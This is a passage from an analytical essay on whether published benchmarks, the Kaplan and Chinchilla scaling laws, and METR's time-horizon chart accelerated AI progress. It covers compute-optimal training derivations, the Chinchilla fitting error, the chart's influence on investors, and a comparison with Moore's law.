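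The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Models kept improving on it, but at the same rate as before. Of the tests in the data, it is the closest to one that nobody was trying to improve on. The overall pattern resembles the earlier example, with general progress everywhere and an additional gain where developers concentrated their training.

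Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies wanted improvement and a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 also involves programming and is scored by a computer, but it showed no detected speed-up, so checkable tasks were apparently not enough. Developers would also have had to train models for its unusual conditions, and Epoch AI thinks they had not. However, the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

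This evidence suggests that directed effort explains part of the improvement, but it does not show that a benchmark directed that effort. Companies had commercial reasons to want models that were better at programming. Within the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have raised scores on dozens of tests at once.

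Timing also can't show that a particular benchmark caused faster progress. The 60 benchmarks in the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues ranged in age from 1 to 114 months, an average of about one new benchmark every two months. Whenever progress speeds up, someone will have published a benchmark shortly before. Most of the tests that companies used in 2024 had already been available during the slower years before the speed-up. Developers changed how they used such tests once they had a training method that let models learn from checkable answers.

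The gains from additional computing power also have to be subtracted from the total. Over the whole period, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 of that, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The rest came from larger training runs, and a benchmark contributed to that part only if it helped persuade someone to pay for those runs.

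### Did popular tests saturate sooner?

If developers concentrate on widely watched benchmarks, those benchmarks should saturate sooner than obscure ones. Akhtar and colleagues tested a version of this prediction by comparing each benchmark's saturation with its citations and with the number of company reports that mentioned it. After they adjusted for the benchmarks' age, the correlation was 0.22 for citations and 0.05 for company reports, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

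This is evidence against the simple view that each benchmark raises its own scores, but only weak evidence against directed effort in general. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five company reports, or be widely cited, to enter the study, so it compares popular tests with very popular ones. A company that trains a model to fix software will also raise the model's scores on programming tests the company has never mentioned. A high saturation index gives little information about how fast the top models reached their scores.

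Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 55% were highly saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target is responsible, but say they cannot identify the cause from their data. A benchmark's age doesn't show which explanation is right, because directed effort, general progress and score inflation have all had longer to raise scores on an older test.

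Such findings can go out of date quickly. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as a test that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, and thought expert design might have helped. By November 2026, the five best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were between 93.8% and 95.8%. Akhtar and colleagues' default method gives these scores, on 120 puzzles, a saturation index of 0.96.

### Finding a comparison group

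Another approach is to measure everything else that could have raised the scores and see what is left over for the benchmark. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite an earlier finding that the computing power a model used explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. The other 29% doesn't measure the ImageNet contest's influence. ImageNet was available to everyone who built these models, so it can't explain why one did better than another, but it could still have raised all their scores by anything from zero to a very large amount. Some teams may also have bought more computing power because they wanted to win, in which case part of the 71% is due to the contest.

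None of these analyses has a proper comparison group. Akhtar and colleagues' list of future work includes causal studies that compare different levels of exposure.

Random assignment could provide the comparison, although publishing some tests might draw effort away from the other skills, as in the example of the ten teams. Suppose a benchmark maker prepares twenty pairs of tests, matched for difficulty and commercial value, and tosses a coin to decide which test in each pair to publish. It keeps the others secret and runs new models on both. After a year, the average score has risen from 20% to 71% on the published tests and from 20% to 56% on the secret ones. At the secret tests' rate of 3 points a month, the 15-point difference means that publication brought the higher scores forward by about five months.

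To find out how much of that was real skill, the maker would need new questions for the published tests, in a different format. If models scored 65% on those, about three of the five months would be real acceleration and the rest score inflation. The experiment would also underestimate the benefit, because methods that developers invented for the published tests would raise scores on the secret tests too, shrinking the gap between the two. A benchmark that inspired a general advance, as ImageNet may have done, could show almost no effect.

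## What did published scaling laws change about how models are trained?

The effect of a scaling law is easier to estimate than that of a benchmark like ImageNet or ARC-AGI, because nobody can rerun the past decade without the benchmark. A scaling law leads to a training recipe, so researchers can calculate how much computing power developers would have needed with the old one. The best-known change came in March 2022, when DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that the largest language models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they had been trained on.

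### Splitting a fixed budget

Before training a language model, a developer has to choose its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it will read, D. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The whole run therefore takes

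C ≈ 6ND

operations. On a fixed budget, a model twice as large can read only half as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper, describe the final pretraining loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from having too little training text.

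Because D = C/(6N), the loss on a fixed budget depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b.

The best size is the one at which making the model slightly larger would lower the size term by exactly as much as it raised the data term. Setting the derivative to zero gives

aA/N^a = bB/D^b,

and solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a + b)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a + b)), where G = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a + b)).

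If a and b are equal, the model size N and the amount of training text D should both grow as the square root of the computing budget. A developer with 100 times as much computing power should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. If b is larger than a, the data term shrinks quickly as the text grows, so more of any extra budget should go into model size.

### The rules of 2020 and 2022

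In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied how to divide a compute budget C between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5.

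| Increase in computing power | 2020 rule: model size | 2020 rule: text | 2022 rule: model size and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Hoffmann and colleagues reached their result in three ways, using more than 400 models. First, they trained models of various sizes for four lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss for each amount of computation. Second, they fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the model size within each, which produced U-shaped curves of loss against model size, with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

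Hoffmann and colleagues blame the earlier result partly on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it gradually so that a run ends with fine adjustments. They say the 2020 study used the same schedule for every model and took some of its losses from the middle of a run, before the fine adjustments. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. This distorted the shortest runs most, so the best model for a small budget looked smaller than it was, and the best size seemed to grow faster with the budget than it does.

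The 2020 study also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found another cause: the study left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small model, but that share shrinks to very little as models grow.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule would eventually fail, because it increases the training text so slowly that, at some budget, the predicted loss falls below what any model could achieve with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away. OpenAI's GPT-3 came later that year and used about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND approximation, about a third of their estimate.

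### Gopher and Chinchilla

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then trained larger models without using more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. These developers favored model size over text even more than the 2020 rule did, since that rule calls for some additional text as the compute budget grows.

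To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Their published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28) give the following predicted losses.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
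| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, while its additional training data lowers it by 0.09. This seemingly small net improvement made a clear difference on exams. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language problems. It needs about a quarter as much computing power to run as Gopher, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

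Before Gopher and Chinchilla appeared, 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat the June 2023 forecast in March 2022. At the pace the forecasters expected, going from Gopher's score to Chinchilla's would have taken about 14 months. But Gopher had already beaten the June 2022 forecast with the old training recipe. The forecasters were therefore too pessimistic in general, and the 14 months probably overstates what the new recipe added.

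The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and made small changes to the mix of texts and how they were split into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two runs at large scale. Their smaller experiments are better evidence for the rule, and gave similar results on two other collections of text, one of web pages and one of computer code.

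### An error in one of the fits

The published constants do not quite match how DeepMind built Chinchilla. When compute is split optimally between parameters (N) and training tokens (D), aA/N^a should equal bB/D^b, but for Chinchilla the values are 0.028 and 0.046. By the formula, DeepMind should have trained an even smaller model on about 70 tokens per parameter. It used 20, in line with the results of the other two methods.

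In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated the mismatch. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a figure in DeepMind's paper that plotted each model as a dot by size and computing power, with colour showing the loss. They fitted the formula to 240 of these points and got noticeably different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

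DeepMind's margins of error had also looked suspiciously narrow. The paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs to justify. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them. This made the errors look so small that the program stopped before it found the best constants. The paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

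The corrected constants leave the practical advice unchanged, since the best ratio is still about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite two other teams that found model size and training text should grow at roughly equal rates, though one of them found that better text lowers the best ratio.

The correction matters more for estimates of how much the rule helped. The new constants predict losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half as large as in the original calculation.

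### How much computing power the new rule saved

Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a certain loss, the gain is 2.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules and trained no new models to do so. They assumed that a developer with budget C would follow the 2020 rule, N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. They put these values into the 2022 loss formula to get the loss the developer would have reached. They then found the smallest budget that could reach the same loss with the best choice of N and D. The gain is C divided by that budget.

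A typical notable model in 2023 had an estimated training budget of C = 1.3 × 10²² operations. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with that budget would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.22. With the best split between model size and training data, the developer could reach the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, a gain of a factor of 3.7.

The gain depends heavily on scale. At about 10¹⁹ operations, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two rules produce almost the same model and the gain is close to 1. As the budget grows, the 2020 rule leaves the model increasingly short of training text. The data term, which falls only roughly as C^(−0.076), comes to dominate the reducible part of the loss (everything above E). With the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15), about twice as fast. The gain therefore grows, eventually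 as about the square root of the budget, so a hundredfold increase in computing power makes it about ten times larger.

The gain starts near 1 and grows this slowly, so it stays below 10 across much of the range in use, as Gundlach and colleagues say. But their formula passes 10 at about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and Gopher was trained with twice that many. Their statement is true of most models but not of the largest ones, which matter most for how early a new capability arrives.

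It also rests on the assumption that developers had followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what recipe many models used. For Gopher's compute budget, the rule gives a model of about 720 billion parameters trained on only 115 billion tokens, and nobody built anything like that. Starting from Gopher as DeepMind trained it, the same method gives a much smaller gain, and the corrected constants reduce it further.

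| Starting point | Operations | Gain with the 2022 constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule, typical notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 2020 rule, Gopher's budget | 5.0 × 10²³ | 13 | 6 |
| Gopher as trained | 5.0 × 10²³ | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM as trained | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 | 1.7 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also estimated the gain from switching rules, at a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues believed that developers had stayed close to the 2020 rule, because GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM had 1.4. But under Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule, GPT-3's training budget would have gone to a much larger model with about 0.2 tokens per parameter.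 The two studies therefore disagree about what the 2020 rule was, and Ho and colleagues' version is closer to what developers did.

For the large models that existed in early 2022, the most plausible gain is about twofold, and fourfold is a generous estimate. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that developers' computing power doubled about every six months. At that rate, if nobody had discovered the better split, growth in computing power would have matched a twofold gain in about six months and a fourfold gain in about a year.

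That is a substantial effect for one paper. Ho and colleagues estimate that improvements in pretraining methods together halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Better use of the budget was worth roughly eight months of the whole field's work on methods, or sixteen on the generous estimate. The switch to the Transformer from LSTMs, an older type of network, was much more important. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from that switch on their typical 2023 budget, though they extrapolated it from very small models.

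### How quickly developers changed course

Epoch AI's list of the data used to train models with downloadable weights shows how the ratio changed after the DeepMind paper. Chinchilla, which DeepMind never released, is included for comparison.

| Model | Announced | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2.2 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.1 |
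| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 19 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 |

BLOOM and GLM came out a few months after the Chinchilla paper but still used the old ratio of parameters to training tokens, probably because their developers had settled the designs before they read it. Meta's LLaMA came out eleven months after the paper. Its largest model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly the same as Chinchilla, and Meta is unlikely to have arrived at those numbers independently. Among these developers, at least, the published result changed practice within a year.

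UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, doesn't fit this account, because it already had 50 training tokens per parameter in May 2022, six weeks after DeepMind's paper. Google's researchers may have heard of the result early, or they may have had their own reasons for training a small model for a long time.

Developers went on to train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training text to active parameters grew by a factor of 3.1 a year after 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends. This doesn't mean the rule was wrong, because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of using the model afterwards.

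Suppose a developer wants a model as good as Chinchilla but half the size. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters reaches the same loss if it is trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. This training takes about 30% more computing power than Chinchilla's. But a model in use needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller one takes half as much computing power to run. After it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users, it has saved as much computing power as the extra training used. A popular service can easily process more tokens than that.

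Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives developers another reason to train small models, since they may have to pay for dozens of attempts at every problem. Small models also run on cheaper machines, which matters a lot to people who download them.

Part of the increase comes from how Epoch AI counts parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. According to Epoch AI, it had 484 training tokens per active parameter, but only 15.5 per parameter when all parameters are counted. Neither figure is strictly comparable with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because DeepMind derived that ratio from models that use all their parameters for every token.

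The rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore guided the design of large open models for only about two years, but the formula behind it has stayed in use longer. Developers can use it to calculate how much extra text will make up for a smaller model, as in the example of the 35-billion-parameter model. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers have used DeepMind's constants to study this trade-off.

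### Did the 2020 rule hold developers back?

If a published estimate can speed up progress by improving how developers spend their budgets, a wrong one can slow it down. Hoffmann and colleagues link the very large models of 2020 and 2021 directly to the earlier study and to GPT-3. A better split between model size and training data would have made training 2 to 4 times as efficient, so the developers of models like Gopher wasted between half and three-quarters of their training budgets.

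Developers would not necessarily have done better if OpenAI had published nothing. According to Kaplan and colleagues, researchers had been wasting computing power in a different way, usually by training a model until it had almost stopped improving. They could have reached the same loss with less computing power by training a larger model and stopping early. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.7 times larger would need 65% less computing power. DeepMind's paper also says that developers should stop well before the lowest possible loss.

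The 2020 rule corrected one mistake but encouraged the opposite one. If both estimates are roughly right, the waste it introduced in the largest models was about as large as the waste it removed. The 65% figure is uncertain, though, because it depends on the same measurements that led to the wrong exponents. The rule would also have added little waste at modest budgets, where the two rules nearly agree.

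The 2020 paper also showed that loss had fallen smoothly as models grew over many orders of magnitude. This gave developers and their investors a reason to try much larger models, which probably mattered more than the split. A laboratory that spends ten times as much and wastes half still gets a better model. The rule may therefore have slowed developers compared with a correct one published in 2020, but sped them up compared with having no scaling law.

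The 2022 paper's gain of 2 to 4 is measured against models whose designers had an inaccurate rule to work from, so some of that gain came from correcting an error that publication had spread. An estimate of how publishing scaling laws has affected AI progress overall should not count that correction as new acceleration.

### If DeepMind had kept the result to itself

The calculations so far compare a world with the better rule to one in which nobody ever finds it. Keeping the paper secret would have had a smaller effect than that, because DeepMind would still have known the rule and could have trained Chinchilla, so the first model of that quality might not have arrived any later. Publication could bring later capabilities forward only by helping DeepMind's rivals, and only for as long as they would otherwise not have known the rule.

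Any laboratory about to train a giant model could have first tested the 2020 rule with relatively little compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one with the 4.7 billion parameters that the rule calls for and one with 2.8 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. Together, the two runs took less than half a percent of the compute used to train Gopher.

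OpenAI may already have done something similar. Some months before the DeepMind paper, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an online meeting that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more computing power, according to The Decoder's 2021 article *OpenAI*. Since C ≈ 6ND, using much more computing power to train a model of about the same size requires training it on much more text, which is what DeepMind later recommended.

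This evidence is suggestive but weak. The account comes from notes that one participant posted and then took down at Altman's request. Altman also mentioned better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, and the extra computing power could have been for either. A remark about plans also doesn't show that OpenAI had worked out the right ratio. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI probably understood scaling laws better when it trained GPT-4 than it had in 2020, but they cannot tell whether that understanding came from OpenAI's own experiments or from DeepMind's paper.

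The other developers' record is the best reason to think that secrecy would have made a difference. The check would have taken as little compute in 2020, yet 26 months passed between the two papers. During those months Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind itself, and Microsoft with Nvidia all trained models of more than 130 billion parameters on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Once a respected laboratory had published a rule, it seems that hardly anyone with a large budget thought it worth testing, or that those who did kept quiet.

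Without the paper, someone would probably have noticed before long that small models do well when trained on more text, since developers who wanted models that were cheap to run had a reason to try it. Publication probably saved a company that already suspected this, as OpenAI may have, a few months at most. Meta and the other makers of open models had given no sign of knowing it, and could have taken six months to a year longer to find out.

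## Do published trend lines attract investment and set the pace?

DeepMind's scaling law gave developers a method they could use in their next training run. A chart of past progress contains no such method, so it can speed up AI only by changing what people expect, leading investors to pay for more chips or companies to work harder to match the trend. The chart that critics most often say has this effect comes from METR, a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

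### From human task times to a trend

The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours.

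To get these times, METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. When several people succeeded at a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, where an ordinary average would give 2.5. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed while being timed.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. It fitted a curve to the results, which gives the chance p that a model completes a task of human length t:

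p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1. With that slope, the formula gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

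Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Later updates gave shorter doubling times.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
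| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figures are from METR (2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 3.6-month figure and credits The Information with the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

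### How much weight the line can bear

Some of the measured change in pace comes from changes to the tasks. In January METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and revised or removed many of the old tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shrank from 165 days to 131. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the task lengths at the top of the scale were mostly estimates.

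The slope of the trend is still much more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under three hours to more than twelve. METR has published a list of cautions by one of the main authors on its time horizon paper, who sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

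Equal steps on the chart may also not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so the chart probably makes progress in those years look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

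The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though many readers take it for the time an AI system can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are more like work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the project. On tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

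By the time of METR's February 2026 progress report, the enlarged set was nearly saturated too. From May, METR's web page for the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

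Extending the trend line to ordinary work risks a large error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such projections with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections came from forecasters who had converted scores on another index into METR's units, so the gap is stronger evidence against their extrapolation than against METR's measurements.

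### Investors who cite the chart

*2026*, an essay published that January by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the performance of long-horizon agents as the "one exponential curve to bet on". It cites METR's seven-month doubling time and projects that agents will reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The essay assumes that agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take four doublings, or 28 months at that pace. METR's newer figures already showed faster growth when the essay was published. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching eight hours would take just over 14 months.

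A second investor essay, *Software, meet your new user*, cites METR for the claim that the longest task an agent can complete autonomously grew from 2 hours to 12 in a year. This misreads the measure, because a model with a 12-hour horizon completes some longer tasks and fails many shorter ones. The citation still shows that METR's chart reaches investors.

The press has made much larger claims. A New York Times article from April 2026, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the curve going. It also suggests that it is perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" to say the chart is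 holding up the world's stock markets.

Other accounts confirm that METR's chart attracts attention. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes a technology world that follows each update closely, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart. But The Star's article gives no source for its statement about why companies spent the money. Sequoia's essay doesn't name any investment the firm made because of the chart, and it gives other reasons for optimism, mainly that coding agents such as Claude Code had become much more capable in the preceding weeks. An investor who had watched one of those agents work might have reached the same conclusion without the chart.

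### Did the money follow the chart?

Developers were rapidly increasing their computing power long before March 2025. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, cites a later finding that computing power had historically grown by a factor of three to four a year, and time horizons at about the same rate. That correlation is at least as consistent with spending lengthening time horizons as with the published trend attracting investment.

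METR's revisions offer a way to separate the effect of its chart on investment from the effect of the models' actual abilities. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Neither revision changed the models themselves, so investors who follow the chart should have reacted to both, while those who judge AI by using it or by its sales should have ignored them. Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, so the share prices of chip suppliers are probably the best place to look for a reaction. The March correction was small compared with METR's margins of error, so even investors who follow the chart closely might reasonably have ignored it.

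The acceleration from a given amount of extra money is easier to estimate. Suppose developers' computing power doubles every six months, the rate in the previous section, and the chart persuades investors to pay for 10% more computing power than they otherwise would. Developers would then reach each level about 25 days early. With 50% more, they would reach it three and a half months early, and reaching it a full year early would take four times the spending. These figures assume that the extra money buys chips at the old price, which it would not if suppliers were already selling everything they could make.

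The effect could be much larger if the chart prevented a collapse. Journalists have used it as evidence that the AI boom is not a bubble. If investors had been close to withdrawing and stayed because of the chart, it would account for a large share of the spending rather than an extra 10%. The remark about the stock market refers to this scenario. Investors would have had to trust the chart more than the companies' revenue and their own experience of the products, which seems unlikely for those who supplied most of the money.

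### The comparison with Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. The Star compares METR's chart to this forecast. Critics of METR make the same comparison as a warning, because people in the chip industry came to think the forecast had helped cause the progress it predicted.

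Carver Mead, who coined the name "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that the curve looks like a law of physics in retrospect, but that for the people living through it, the law is about "what you're allowed to believe". In 2000 Moore said his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies had accepted that chips would improve at this rate and knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so they all invested enough to keep up.

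The industry also had a practical reason to agree on a pace. A new generation of chips needs new equipment, materials and design software from different companies. Suppose one supplier would be ready in two years, another in three and a third in four. The chips arrive after four years, and the fastest supplier waits two years for customers. If they all agree on a date three years away, the fastest can move some engineers to other work, the slowest can hire more, and the chips arrive a year sooner. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that gave suppliers such dates and the dimensions each generation would need.

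Mead and Moore knew the industry as well as anyone, but they could not observe how it would have developed without the forecast. Fear of falling behind a competitor would have pushed companies to invest even without a published curve. In 1975 Moore changed his prediction from a doubling every year to one every two years because he expected progress to slow, so the forecast was not completely self-fulfilling. The coordination argument is more convincing than the psychological one, and it applies more to the detailed roadmaps than to Moore's original curve.

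METR's chart lacks most of what made the chip industry's roadmaps useful. Chip companies wrote the roadmaps as their own plans, while METR is an outside tester that reports on models after they are public. An equipment maker can design a machine for a given feature size, but a chip designer or power company can't plan around a target of a 40-hour time horizon. METR's estimates are also too imprecise for scheduling. The top of its interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom, and models take about seven and a half months to improve by that much at the current pace. Scaling laws and data-centre orders are closer to a roadmap, because a developer can use them to work out what to buy and roughly what it will get.

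AI companies do face the competitive pressure that Moore described, but there is little evidence that the published trend line set their pace. METR drew the line in 2025 through models released since 2019, so their developers could not have been trying to keep up with it. Companies did not settle into its seven-month doubling afterward, either. At that rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, models would reach a horizon of one working week in spring 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in September 2026, a year and a half early, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

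The faster pace also began before publication. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of 104 days, close to the 3.6 months in the latest update. If publishing the chart had sped up development a lot, the curve should have steepened again after March 2025.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow back to the seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027, once developers had used up the easy gains from expanding reinforcement learning. By November 2026 it had not. Someone who believes the forecast is self-fulfilling could argue that the chart prevented the slowdown. Competition to stay on the curve is one possible reason, but AI systems had also begun to help with the research. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would sustain the faster growth even if developers ignored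 the chart.

### The dispute over METR's chart

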